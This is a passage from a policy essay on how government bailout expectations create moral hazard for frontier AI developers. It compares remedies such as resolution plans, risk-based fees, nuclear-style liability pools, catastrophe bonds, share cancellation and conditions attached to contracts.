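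The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already limits the first power. The Federal Reserve can no longer lend to save a single failing company, and must instead use programmes open to a broad group of solvent borrowers. The Fed's rules require at least five eligible borrowers. David Sacks, the White House official who ruled out a bailout, counted at least five major frontier developers, so an emergency programme for the whole industry might be legal. The law is therefore better at preventing the rescue of one careless developer than of five. This could strengthen collective moral hazard, since a developer would be more likely to be rescued if its rivals had taken the same risks.

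Dodd-Frank also created a procedure for winding up large financial companies. The FDIC can take control of one, keep its essential operations running in a temporary company, and impose the losses on shareholders and lenders. Large banks must write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. These measures reduce the damage from a collapse, which makes a government's refusal to rescue a company more believable, but they don't cover AI developers.

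Even for banks, the US government has sometimes protected more people than it promised to. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, shareholders lost their investment and senior managers lost their jobs. But officials used an emergency exception to protect every depositor, including those whose balances far exceeded the insured limit. A government therefore seems to find it easier to keep a promise not to rescue owners than a promise not to rescue customers.

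Congress can also repeal its own limits on rescues. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion rescue fund within about two weeks of the Treasury's request. A legal limit would still make a rescue slower and more visible, which might prevent it if a developer was about to run out of money over a weekend.

Passing a binding law would be difficult. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The White House has ruled out a bailout, so Trump might accept a law banning one, though presidents rarely like to give up emergency powers.

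Chari and Kehoe suggest removing a government's temptation to rescue companies instead of its power to do so. In their model, limiting a company's debt relative to its value removes that temptation. In the journal version of *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation*, they conclude that powers to rewrite a failing company's contracts help, but that a government also needs to limit companies' borrowing and tax them on their size. Limiting debt would do less for AI safety, because damages from an accident could bankrupt a developer that had never borrowed. A tax on size is more relevant, because it would discourage a company from becoming too important for the government to let it fail.

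### Keeping companies guessing

Central banks have often preferred constructive ambiguity, deliberately leaving banks unsure whether they would get help. Banks take too much risk when they are certain of a rescue, but they don't believe a central bank that promises never to help. Doubt might at least make them fear failing without help.

Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, gave this practice a formal justification by comparing the cost of rescuing a bank with the social cost of letting it fail. A central bank that can't commit itself to a policy does whichever costs less at the time, and banks arrange their finances to get as much as possible from the help they expect. If the central bank can commit itself, the best policy for many banks is a mixed strategy. It sets a condition, usually that the bank has little uninsured debt, and rescues only some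 of the banks that meet it, chosen at random. Freixas found that this is almost always better than never helping, but that some banks' failure would be so costly that it is best to always rescue them.

*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* presents a similar model, in which a bank holds more capital and cash than the rules require because it is unsure whether it will get help, unless holding them is too expensive.

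A simpler calculation, using the formula from earlier sections, suggests when this might work for AI. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $200 billion and government help would cover the whole loss. If the government refuses to help, the company's collapse costs society $200 billion on top of the harm to outsiders. The last two columns show the sum of safety spending, expected harm to outsiders and the expected cost of a collapse, assuming the help itself costs society nothing.

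| Chance of help | Safety spending ($bn) | Probability of an accident | Total cost if outsiders lose $100bn | Total cost if outsiders lose $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | 0.5% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 1% | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 2% | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 5% | 5.0 | 50.0 |

A 50% chance of help is slightly better than a firm refusal if an accident costs outsiders $100 billion, but a firm refusal is by far the best policy if it costs them $1 trillion. Raising the chance of help from zero to 50% halves the share of accidents that end in collapse but doubles the number of accidents, so the expected cost of collapses stays the same. The change saves some safety spending but increases the harm to outsiders. Ambiguity about help therefore suits bank failures, which mostly hurt people who dealt with the bank, better than it suits rare, extreme AI accidents.

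The table also assumes that the government can stick to its lottery. After an accident, the cheaper option is as tempting as before, so officials would have to leave the decision to chance even though they knew which outcome they preferred. Freixas's result holds only for a central bank that can commit itself, so ambiguity doesn't avoid time inconsistency.

Companies may also have little doubt that the government would protect the largest firms. Freixas acknowledges that ambiguity gives way to "too big to fail" once a bank is large enough, and frontier developers are few and large. *Optimal Regulation without Commitment* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2019) studies companies that don't know whether their regulator will keep to its rules under pressure. Such companies learn from what the government does, but some refusals teach them very little. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that the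 government would always refuse help, and a 50% chance that it would refuse a small company 90% of the time and a large one 10% of the time. Seeing it refuse a small company would raise their estimate that it always refuses only to 53%, while seeing it refuse a large one would raise it to 91%. The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, a chatbot company that filed for protection from its creditors in October 2026, is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would treat OpenAI.

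Ambiguity also makes favouritism easier, because nobody can check officials' decisions against a policy they never announced. If a government that plays favourites leaves its intentions unclear, a developer with friends in office may feel fairly sure of help while its rivals expect none. A developer might then find it cheaper to win over officials than to spend more on safety.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

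The American government's handling of two investment banks in 2008 shows what can happen when companies have to guess whether they will be rescued. In March the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns. Its shareholders lost most of their money, but its lenders did not. In September the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A week later it refused to put public money into a sale of Lehman Brothers, which was larger than Bear Stearns, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion.

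Lenders had six months after the government rescued Bear Stearns to wonder whether it would also rescue Lehman, but the doubt did little to restrain many of them. The Reserve Primary Fund, which investors regarded as nearly as safe as a bank account, still held $785 million of Lehman's debt. When that debt became almost worthless, the fund could no longer repay investors in full, and they rushed to withdraw money from similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them. Uncertainty about which companies the government would save next helped spread the panic.

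The US government's refusal to save Lehman Brothers didn't make later refusals more believable. Hett and Schmidt found that lenders to large financial companies became even less watchful afterwards.

The collapse of Lehman Brothers is an imperfect test of constructive ambiguity, the policy of deliberately leaving lenders unsure whether the government will rescue a company. Officials later said they had no legal power to save Lehman, so the uncertainty may not have been deliberate, though the economist Laurence Ball disputes their claim about the law. A failure that large might have caused a panic under any policy. The economist John Taylor argued that confusion about the government's next steps did more damage than the bankruptcy, which would support the objection that ambiguity worsens panics. AI developers have fewer lenders who can demand their money overnight, but their customers and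 staff could leave quickly if they were unsure whether the company would survive.

### Why doubt about enforcement is different

Uncertainty about a rescue can make a company more careful because it can't count on help, but uncertainty about whether a rule will be enforced makes it less careful because it may escape the penalty. In an earlier example, a developer skipped a $600 million round of testing once it expected officials to waive most of the penalty. Uncertainty about enforcement would help only if the developer had previously expected none, and even then clear enforcement would be better. A regulator can still keep its inspection dates secret, as long as companies know what will happen if they are caught.

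No-bailout pledges mostly don't rule out limits on developers' liability. The draft House resolution rejected "exceptional regulatory support", as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reported, but only for companies facing insolvency or collapse. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, report that on 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They think such limits would protect developers from damages after attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

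Developers may already expect officials to hesitate before ordering a shutdown. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior executives at AI companies have been rehearsing for a public revolt after a major incident. The executives see the economy's dependence on AI spending as one obstacle to a shutdown.

Fixed triggers, which set in advance what officials must do after a particular event, would leave them less room to hesitate. Freixas and Parigi, in *Rules vs. discretion in times of financial innovation*, show that even an unbiased regulator may prefer a bailout once a bank is in trouble, which is why compulsory limits on what banks can do sometimes work better than discretion. White and Walther show that officials may also hesitate because imposing losses on a bank's creditors can reveal that the regulator knows something bad about the bank, and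 so start a run. They find that rules requiring tough action after bad public news improve outcomes. An AI regulator could face the same problem if blocking a release would alarm the developer's investors. If a rule required it to act on a published test result, its action would reveal nothing beyond that result.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, combines fixed triggers with discretion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, but the Department of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown, so a developer could still hope for leniency. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The developer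 in an earlier example earned $8 billion by releasing a model three months early, and defying an order for those 90 days would cost it at most $1.8 billion.

Fixed triggers can also miss important cases. The bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

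It also matters what happens if officials do nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore be lenient by default. If the developer had to wait for the evaluation, understaffing would delay releases instead, and companies would have a reason to want the agency adequately funded.

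Fixed triggers also need an enforcer that politicians can't easily overrule. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a national authority that would license AI companies, much as regulators license national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), fees from companies would fund it, so Congress couldn't weaken it by cutting its budget. However, Congress would license companies worth $1 billion or more, which would leave the most important decisions to politicians. Licences would come up for renewal every ten years, but a threat not to renew an indispensable developer's licence would be as hard to believe as a threat not to rescue it. Fee funding could also lead the regulator to go easy on the companies that pay for it. Critics made this complaint about the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated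 American savings institutions until Congress abolished it in 2010.

Several enforcers may make developers doubt they will be protected more than one enforcer would. If three authorities decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being lenient, there is a 22% chance that all three will be. The number of enforcers partly depends on a debate in Congress over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

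### A failure that officials could accept

In the example at the start of this section, the government rescued the developer because a collapse would cost $80 billion and a rescue $30 billion. If the collapse cost only $20 billion, the government would let the company fail even if it had never promised to do so. Anything that makes a developer's failure less damaging therefore makes it more believable that the government will refuse a rescue.

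Competition helps make developers doubt they will be protected, because customers can move to another developer. But customers need to be able to switch quickly, which requires tested alternatives and data in a form that rivals can use. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* notes that AI tools for reading chest X-rays are available in around half of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. If a provider of these tools gets into financial trouble, its lenders, investors and data-centre operators, who have no contract with the hospitals, may decide whether the service continues. Lenders with AI chips as collateral could seize the machines that the hospitals' software depends on.

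Ordinary bankruptcy isn't designed for the failure of an AI developer. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that it may be hard to work out what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its code and data may be combined with parts that belong to others. Dick's *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value* (2026) says the company's value may also depend on unfinished technology and the employees who understand it. If the security staff leave, thieves might copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and use the model without its safeguards. Bankruptcy could therefore create a safety risk, which would give officials another reason to rescue a careless company.

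A government could require each frontier developer to have a plan for its own failure. An administrator would take over immediately, keep critical services running while customers moved elsewhere, and guard the model weights. Shareholders would lose their stake, and the managers responsible for the accident would lose their jobs. The plan would need money that other creditors couldn't claim. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in a single year under its purchase and lease commitments, so 90 days of those bills would come to about $17 billion, or 13% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. An administrator who could cancel some contracts would need less.

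Selling the failed company might not work after an accident. Character Technologies' banker approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but were put off by the lawsuits and regulators, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the technology but would not take over the existing apps, models or users' data. Bankruptcy doesn't generally stop a state from seeking an order against dangerous conduct, even when the state can't collect a fine. But an order against the bankrupt company may not bind whoever buys its technology, so the plan should bar the administrator from transferring the weights to a buyer that refuses the same restrictions.

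A plan like this would also weaken one reason for leniency. Officials who fear that a large fine or a blocked release would bankrupt a developer could enforce the rule anyway, knowing that the hospitals would keep their software. The plan would have much less effect on officials who are lenient because they want their country to win the AI race, since they would still be reluctant to slow down a healthy company. Competition and a good plan might not be enough if an accident revealed a flaw in every leading model and left customers with no safe alternative.

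## Attaching safety conditions to state support

Even if developers don't believe that a government would refuse to help them, the government can still set the conditions of its help in advance. Terrorism insurance shows the danger of waiting. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 2001 attacks, and many then limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because bank loans often require such cover, according to Trout. Congress had to restore the market in a hurry with a federal guarantee.

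*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, argues that a government that promises help before a catastrophe can set conditions in return, such as security requirements, transparency or regular premiums. After an accident, the government may have less bargaining power because it needs the developer more than the developer needs any particular deal.

### Charging for protection

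In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme for disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size, and the government would cover the damages. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely it was.

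In an earlier example, an accident costs society $2,000 billion, and a developer that expects to bear only $100 billion of that cost accepts a 1% chance of an accident. Suppose the developer must also pay a fee equal to the probability of an accident multiplied by the other $1,900 billion. It then takes account of the whole loss, so it spends $4.61 billion on safety and accepts a 0.05% chance. The fee is only $0.95 billion. The fee corrects for limited liability as well as state protection, and because the government collects it beforehand, it could also discourage risks of extinction. Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof against those risks.

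A flat fee would not make the developer more careful, but a fee that falls as the developer takes more care can, even if its level is wrong. If the experts underestimated the danger tenfold, the developer would still accept only about a 0.34% risk.

Trout's survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts say the yearly chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the group predicted that only 15% would, the 30% earn a bonus. People tend to expect their own view to be more common than others think it is, so experts do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to do the same.

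Developers would take part because they know things outsiders don't, and they could report a risk without revealing the secrets behind it. To stop them from understating their own risks, Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. A developer could still exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models to raise their fees. Trout expects this rivalry to stop developers from agreeing to keep all fees low, but it could also distort the fees. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

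A bigger weakness is that Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. A developer that tested its model for an extra month might then pay as much as a careless rival with a model of the same size. If the fee depended on the average risk of five equal developers, each would get only a fifth of the saving from its own care and would accept a 0.21% chance of an accident. That is four times the ideal level but much lower than 1%. Individual fees, which Trout also mentions, would reward care more fully, but only if the experts could tell which developers were careful.

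Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that gives more public money to projects with more contributors. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. In an earlier example, no developer would pay for a $1 billion project that would save each of five developers $350 million. If each contributed $40 million, the project would receive $1 billion, including $800 million from the government. The scheme would need rules against collusion and against one company posing as several.

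Governments have a poor record of charging according to risk. In a longer study of insurance, Trout cites the pricing and financing problems of the US National Flood Insurance Program. Homeowners, who vote, pay the premiums, and Congress has limited how fast these can rise. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. Trout thinks the pricing would probably have caused moral hazard without certain quirks of human psychology. For example, anxious people are more likely to buy insurance and may also protect their homes better. Founders of AI companies tend to be overconfident, so they are unlikely to behave this way.

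The federal terrorism insurance programme doesn't try to price risk, and it recovers money only after an attack. Nuclear operators used to pay the government a fee based on the size of their reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the nuclear regulator (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), gives the rate as $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output, so the operator of a reactor producing 3 million kilowatts would have paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest surplus. But the fee didn't depend on how well an operator trained its staff.

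Private insurers estimated the risk of nuclear accidents better than the government did. Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A government could therefore require AI developers to buy private insurance for the first part of any loss, and base its own fee on what insurers charged.

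A badly priced guarantee could be worse than no guarantee. A developer that sees a 50% chance of escaping half its loss accepts a 0.67% chance of an accident. If the state formally promised to cover that half at a flat price, the developer would accept a 1% chance.

### Making companies pay for each other's accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear industry now bears most of the cost of an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year on average, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a small surcharge, the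 two layers provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle any damage beyond that.

If a nuclear accident causes $10 billion of damage, insurers pay the first $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the rest, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same amount per reactor as the other owners, though it also loses its plant.

Congress created this pool in 1975 to replace the government's promise to pay up to $500 million. At first each reactor's share was at most $5 million, and the government's obligation shrank as new reactors joined. The 80th large reactor was licensed in November 1982, which brought the pool to $400 million. Together with about $160 million of private insurance, this matched the old limit of $560 million and ended the government's obligation for large reactors. Trout attributes the change to concern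 about charity hazard, but that was probably not the only reason, because the advice to President Ford in the White House's *Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1975) emphasised the growing supply of private cover.

A pool of this kind can itself create moral hazard. Suppose five AI developers agree to share any accident damages equally, and an accident would do $100 billion of damage. If damages were its only loss from an accident, a developer that had to pay the full amount would accept a 1% chance of one. In the pool it would pay only $20 billion, so it would spend nothing on safety and accept a 5% chance. The pool improves safety only if its members can make one another take care.

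The nuclear industry's history supports this. Trout observes that operators formed no effective self-regulatory body when Congress created the pool. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body, only after the Three Mile Island accident. They also began paying premiums upfront to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), after the accident.

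Operators have little choice but to join INPO. The regulator requires every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident. Only NEIL sells operators this cover, and it insures only INPO members. INPO's inspections also affect NEIL's premiums. INPO can act against managers too, and it once got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

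Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But stricter government regulation also followed Three Mile Island, and that plant's operator had liability insurance before the accident. Trout stressed in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

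Even within the pool, charges don't seem to reflect risk. *Public Law 94-197* (U.S. Congress, 1975) let the regulator charge less for plants whose size, location or other features made them less hazardous, but the Congressional Research Service describes the charges as equal for all large reactors.

This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI. NEIL has a strong reason to care about safety because a nuclear accident usually wrecks the plant it insures. An AI model could cause a disaster and leave its maker's data centres untouched, so an AI mutual would have to cover harm to third parties. Many American electricity companies had local monopolies and could share safety information without losing customers, while AI developers compete fiercely and guard their methods. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and companies may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

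Trout favours developers forming a mutual insurer. If they don't, he suggests that the government could make insurers cover them through a joint company. If neither exists, he expects the largest developers to insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would be too dependent on their parent companies to restrain them.

### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could also pay investors to take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest every year. If a specified kind of catastrophe happens, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose it.

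The interest would combine a base rate with a second part that depends on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so careful developers would pay less. To get a rating, developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits. A regulator could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

The commentary estimates that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand interest of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.5% of the cost of a $100 billion accident, although by the commentary's estimate the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The incentive would also be tiny at first. If a poor safety rating doubled the interest, a developer would pay another $10 million a year, whereas halving the chance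 of an accident would cost $690 million under the formula in earlier sections.

A disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors who held both would lose on both. Some might avoid the bonds, while others might buy them and bet against technology shares. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. One based on a measurable technical event would be faster but might not correspond to real harm. A trigger based on losses across the industry would avoid arguments about blame, but it would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness among all developers.

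The bonds might be more useful as a source of information, because officials could use their price as an outside estimate of tail risk. If no investor would buy them at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed.

### Making owners and managers pay

A government can rescue a company without protecting its shareholders. In the running example, a developer that expects to escape half of a $200 billion loss accepts a 1% chance of an accident. If the law cancelled existing shares in any rescue, the owners would lose the full $200 billion with or without one, so they would accept only a 0.5% chance. If they thought there was a 40% chance that officials would relent and spare them half the loss, they would accept about 0.6%.

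Officials could keep a promise to cancel a rescued developer's shares more easily than a promise to refuse help. In the previous section's example, the government preferred a $30 billion rescue to a collapse that would cost $80 billion. Cancelling the shares changes neither figure, and the hospitals still keep their software.

The rule has to be public before the accident. If officials decide to cancel the shares afterwards, the developer has already chosen how much to test, and the penalty can influence only other companies. After the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner, TEPCO, accepted strict conditions for state support worth about $60 billion, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. It agreed to put no upper limit on compensation, cut its costs as far as possible and cooperate with a panel investigating its management. These terms came too late to make TEPCO prepare better for a tsunami.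 Acting early also matters legally, because a company can rarely reclaim a manager's pay unless the contract allowed it from the start. In 2015, British regulators began requiring banks to include such terms for senior staff.

Reclaiming pay probably does less than cancelling shares. Suppose a manager will earn a $100 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and the release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost him the bonus. On average he loses only $1 million, so he releases it. Even a founder who could lose $5 billion of shares would lose only $50 million on average. Officials might also hesitate to dismiss managers whose expertise they needed to contain the disaster.

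Cancelling shares doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, and it could make a failing company more reckless. Owners who expect to lose everything in a rescue may gamble on a risky release to avoid needing one.

### Safety duties in return for contracts, loans or leniency

A government can also penalize careless conduct, which happens much more often than accidents. The US Department of Energy does this with the contractors that run its nuclear sites. The department can promise to pay all the damages they would owe after a nuclear accident, so liability gives them almost no reason to take care. Instead, the Congressional Research Service explains, the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for breaking the rules "knowingly and willfully". Fines on non-profit contractors can't exceed their management fee under the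 contract. The Department of Energy (2023) says its promise to pay supports nuclear safety, but it is judging its own scheme.

An AI developer could accept similar duties in return for a government contract, a loan or a limit on its liability. Suppose that skipping a $600 million round of testing would breach a contract worth $3 billion in future profit, and that auditors would have a 25% chance of noticing. If the developer expects officials to cancel the contract whenever auditors notice a breach, its expected loss from skipping the tests is $750 million, so it runs them. If it expects officials to cancel only half the time, the expected loss is $375 million, so it skips the tests. Officials who depend on a developer's models may be as reluctant to cancel its contract as to let the developer fail.

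A contract could make some existing voluntary measures harder to abandon. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the companies set the terms. If this access were a condition of state support, the government could choose the evaluators, limit what the company could redact, and require the evaluators to report problems to officials. It could also reserve the power to stop a release, which, as explained earlier, restrains even companies that fines don't deter.

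Leniency is riskier to offer. In the earlier example of $100 billion in damages, a developer with nothing else to lose spends $1.61 billion on safety. If it accepted safety duties in return for a $20 billion cap on damages, it would spend nothing beyond what the duties required. The public would be worse off unless the duties required at least $1.61 billion of useful safety spending and officials could verify all of it.

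Conditions also have no effect on a company that doesn't want the support. Anthropic, for example, had enough cash in late 2026 to refuse most loans. And governments may use their contracts for purposes other than safety, as the Pentagon did when it penalised Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models.

The White House accord of September 2026 contains some of the right duties, such as outside audits. But it is a weak bargain, because it is voluntary and its reported terms include no benefit that a company would lose by breaking its promises. After Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI, the companies may think they have already received their benefit, continued leniency. If so, the accord could lower the standard of care by making stricter rules seem less likely.

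Breaking the accord could bring more than embarrassment, because a company that falsely told customers it was complying might face a legal claim for deception. The government could make the accord's duties binding by writing them into its contracts with the companies that signed.

### The state as part-owner

Shares would let the public benefit from a developer that it might have to rescue, but non-voting shares would have little direct effect on the developer's incentives. If the state owns 5% of a company, the other owners get 95% of the savings from skipped tests and bear 95% of the losses from an accident, so the balance between the two stays the same. Like a flat fee, the state's stake is the same whether the company is careful or careless.

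The state could influence safety if its shares came with control. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over releases. But officials might use the veto for other purposes, such as making the company release a model sooner.

Owning shares also gives the government a reason not to delay a release, which could reverse a regulator's decision. CBS News reports that critics of the Trump administration's existing stakes see possible conflicts of interest. Suppose that blocking a release would cost a developer $8 billion and avoid a 0.5% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm to outsiders. A regulator that considered only the public's losses would block the release to avoid $0.5 billion of expected harm. If the government owned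 10% of the company, blocking the release would cost it $0.8 billion. Blocking would also protect its shares from the accident, but if they were worth $20 billion, that protection would be worth only $0.1 billion on average, so the government would gain by allowing the release.

One remedy is to have a body other than the regulator hold the shares. Britain created a separate company to manage the bank shares it bought during the financial crisis, so that ministers wouldn't run the banks. A golden share with no right to profits would go further, because it would give the government control without a financial reason to hurry the developer. Neither measure would remove the political temptation to protect a national champion.

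### Comparing the devices

| Device | What it addresses | How enforceable it is | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based fee | Losses that the state and victims would bear | Strong if a law makes it compulsory | Experts can tell careful developers from careless ones |
| Industry pool with a safety body | Each developer's indifference to its rivals' carelessness | Strong if developers need the cover to operate | Fierce competitors will inspect one another honestly |
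| Catastrophe bonds | The lack of a market price for tail risk | Depends on a clear trigger | Investors will buy them, and the safety index will reflect real danger |
| Losses for owners and managers | Expected rescue | Fairly strong if the terms are in law or contracts beforehand | Officials will dismiss managers they need |
| Safety duties tied to support | Expected forbearance, and care that liability doesn't encourage | Only as strong as the threat to withdraw support | Officials will cancel contracts they depend on |
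| State shareholding | Lack of public control over releases | Depends on voting or veto rights | Officials will use their power for safety |

A compulsory fee or pool would need a new law, which would take time to pass but would be hard for a later administration to undo. Officials could add safety duties and penalties for managers to new contracts much sooner, but their successors could drop those terms just as quickly.
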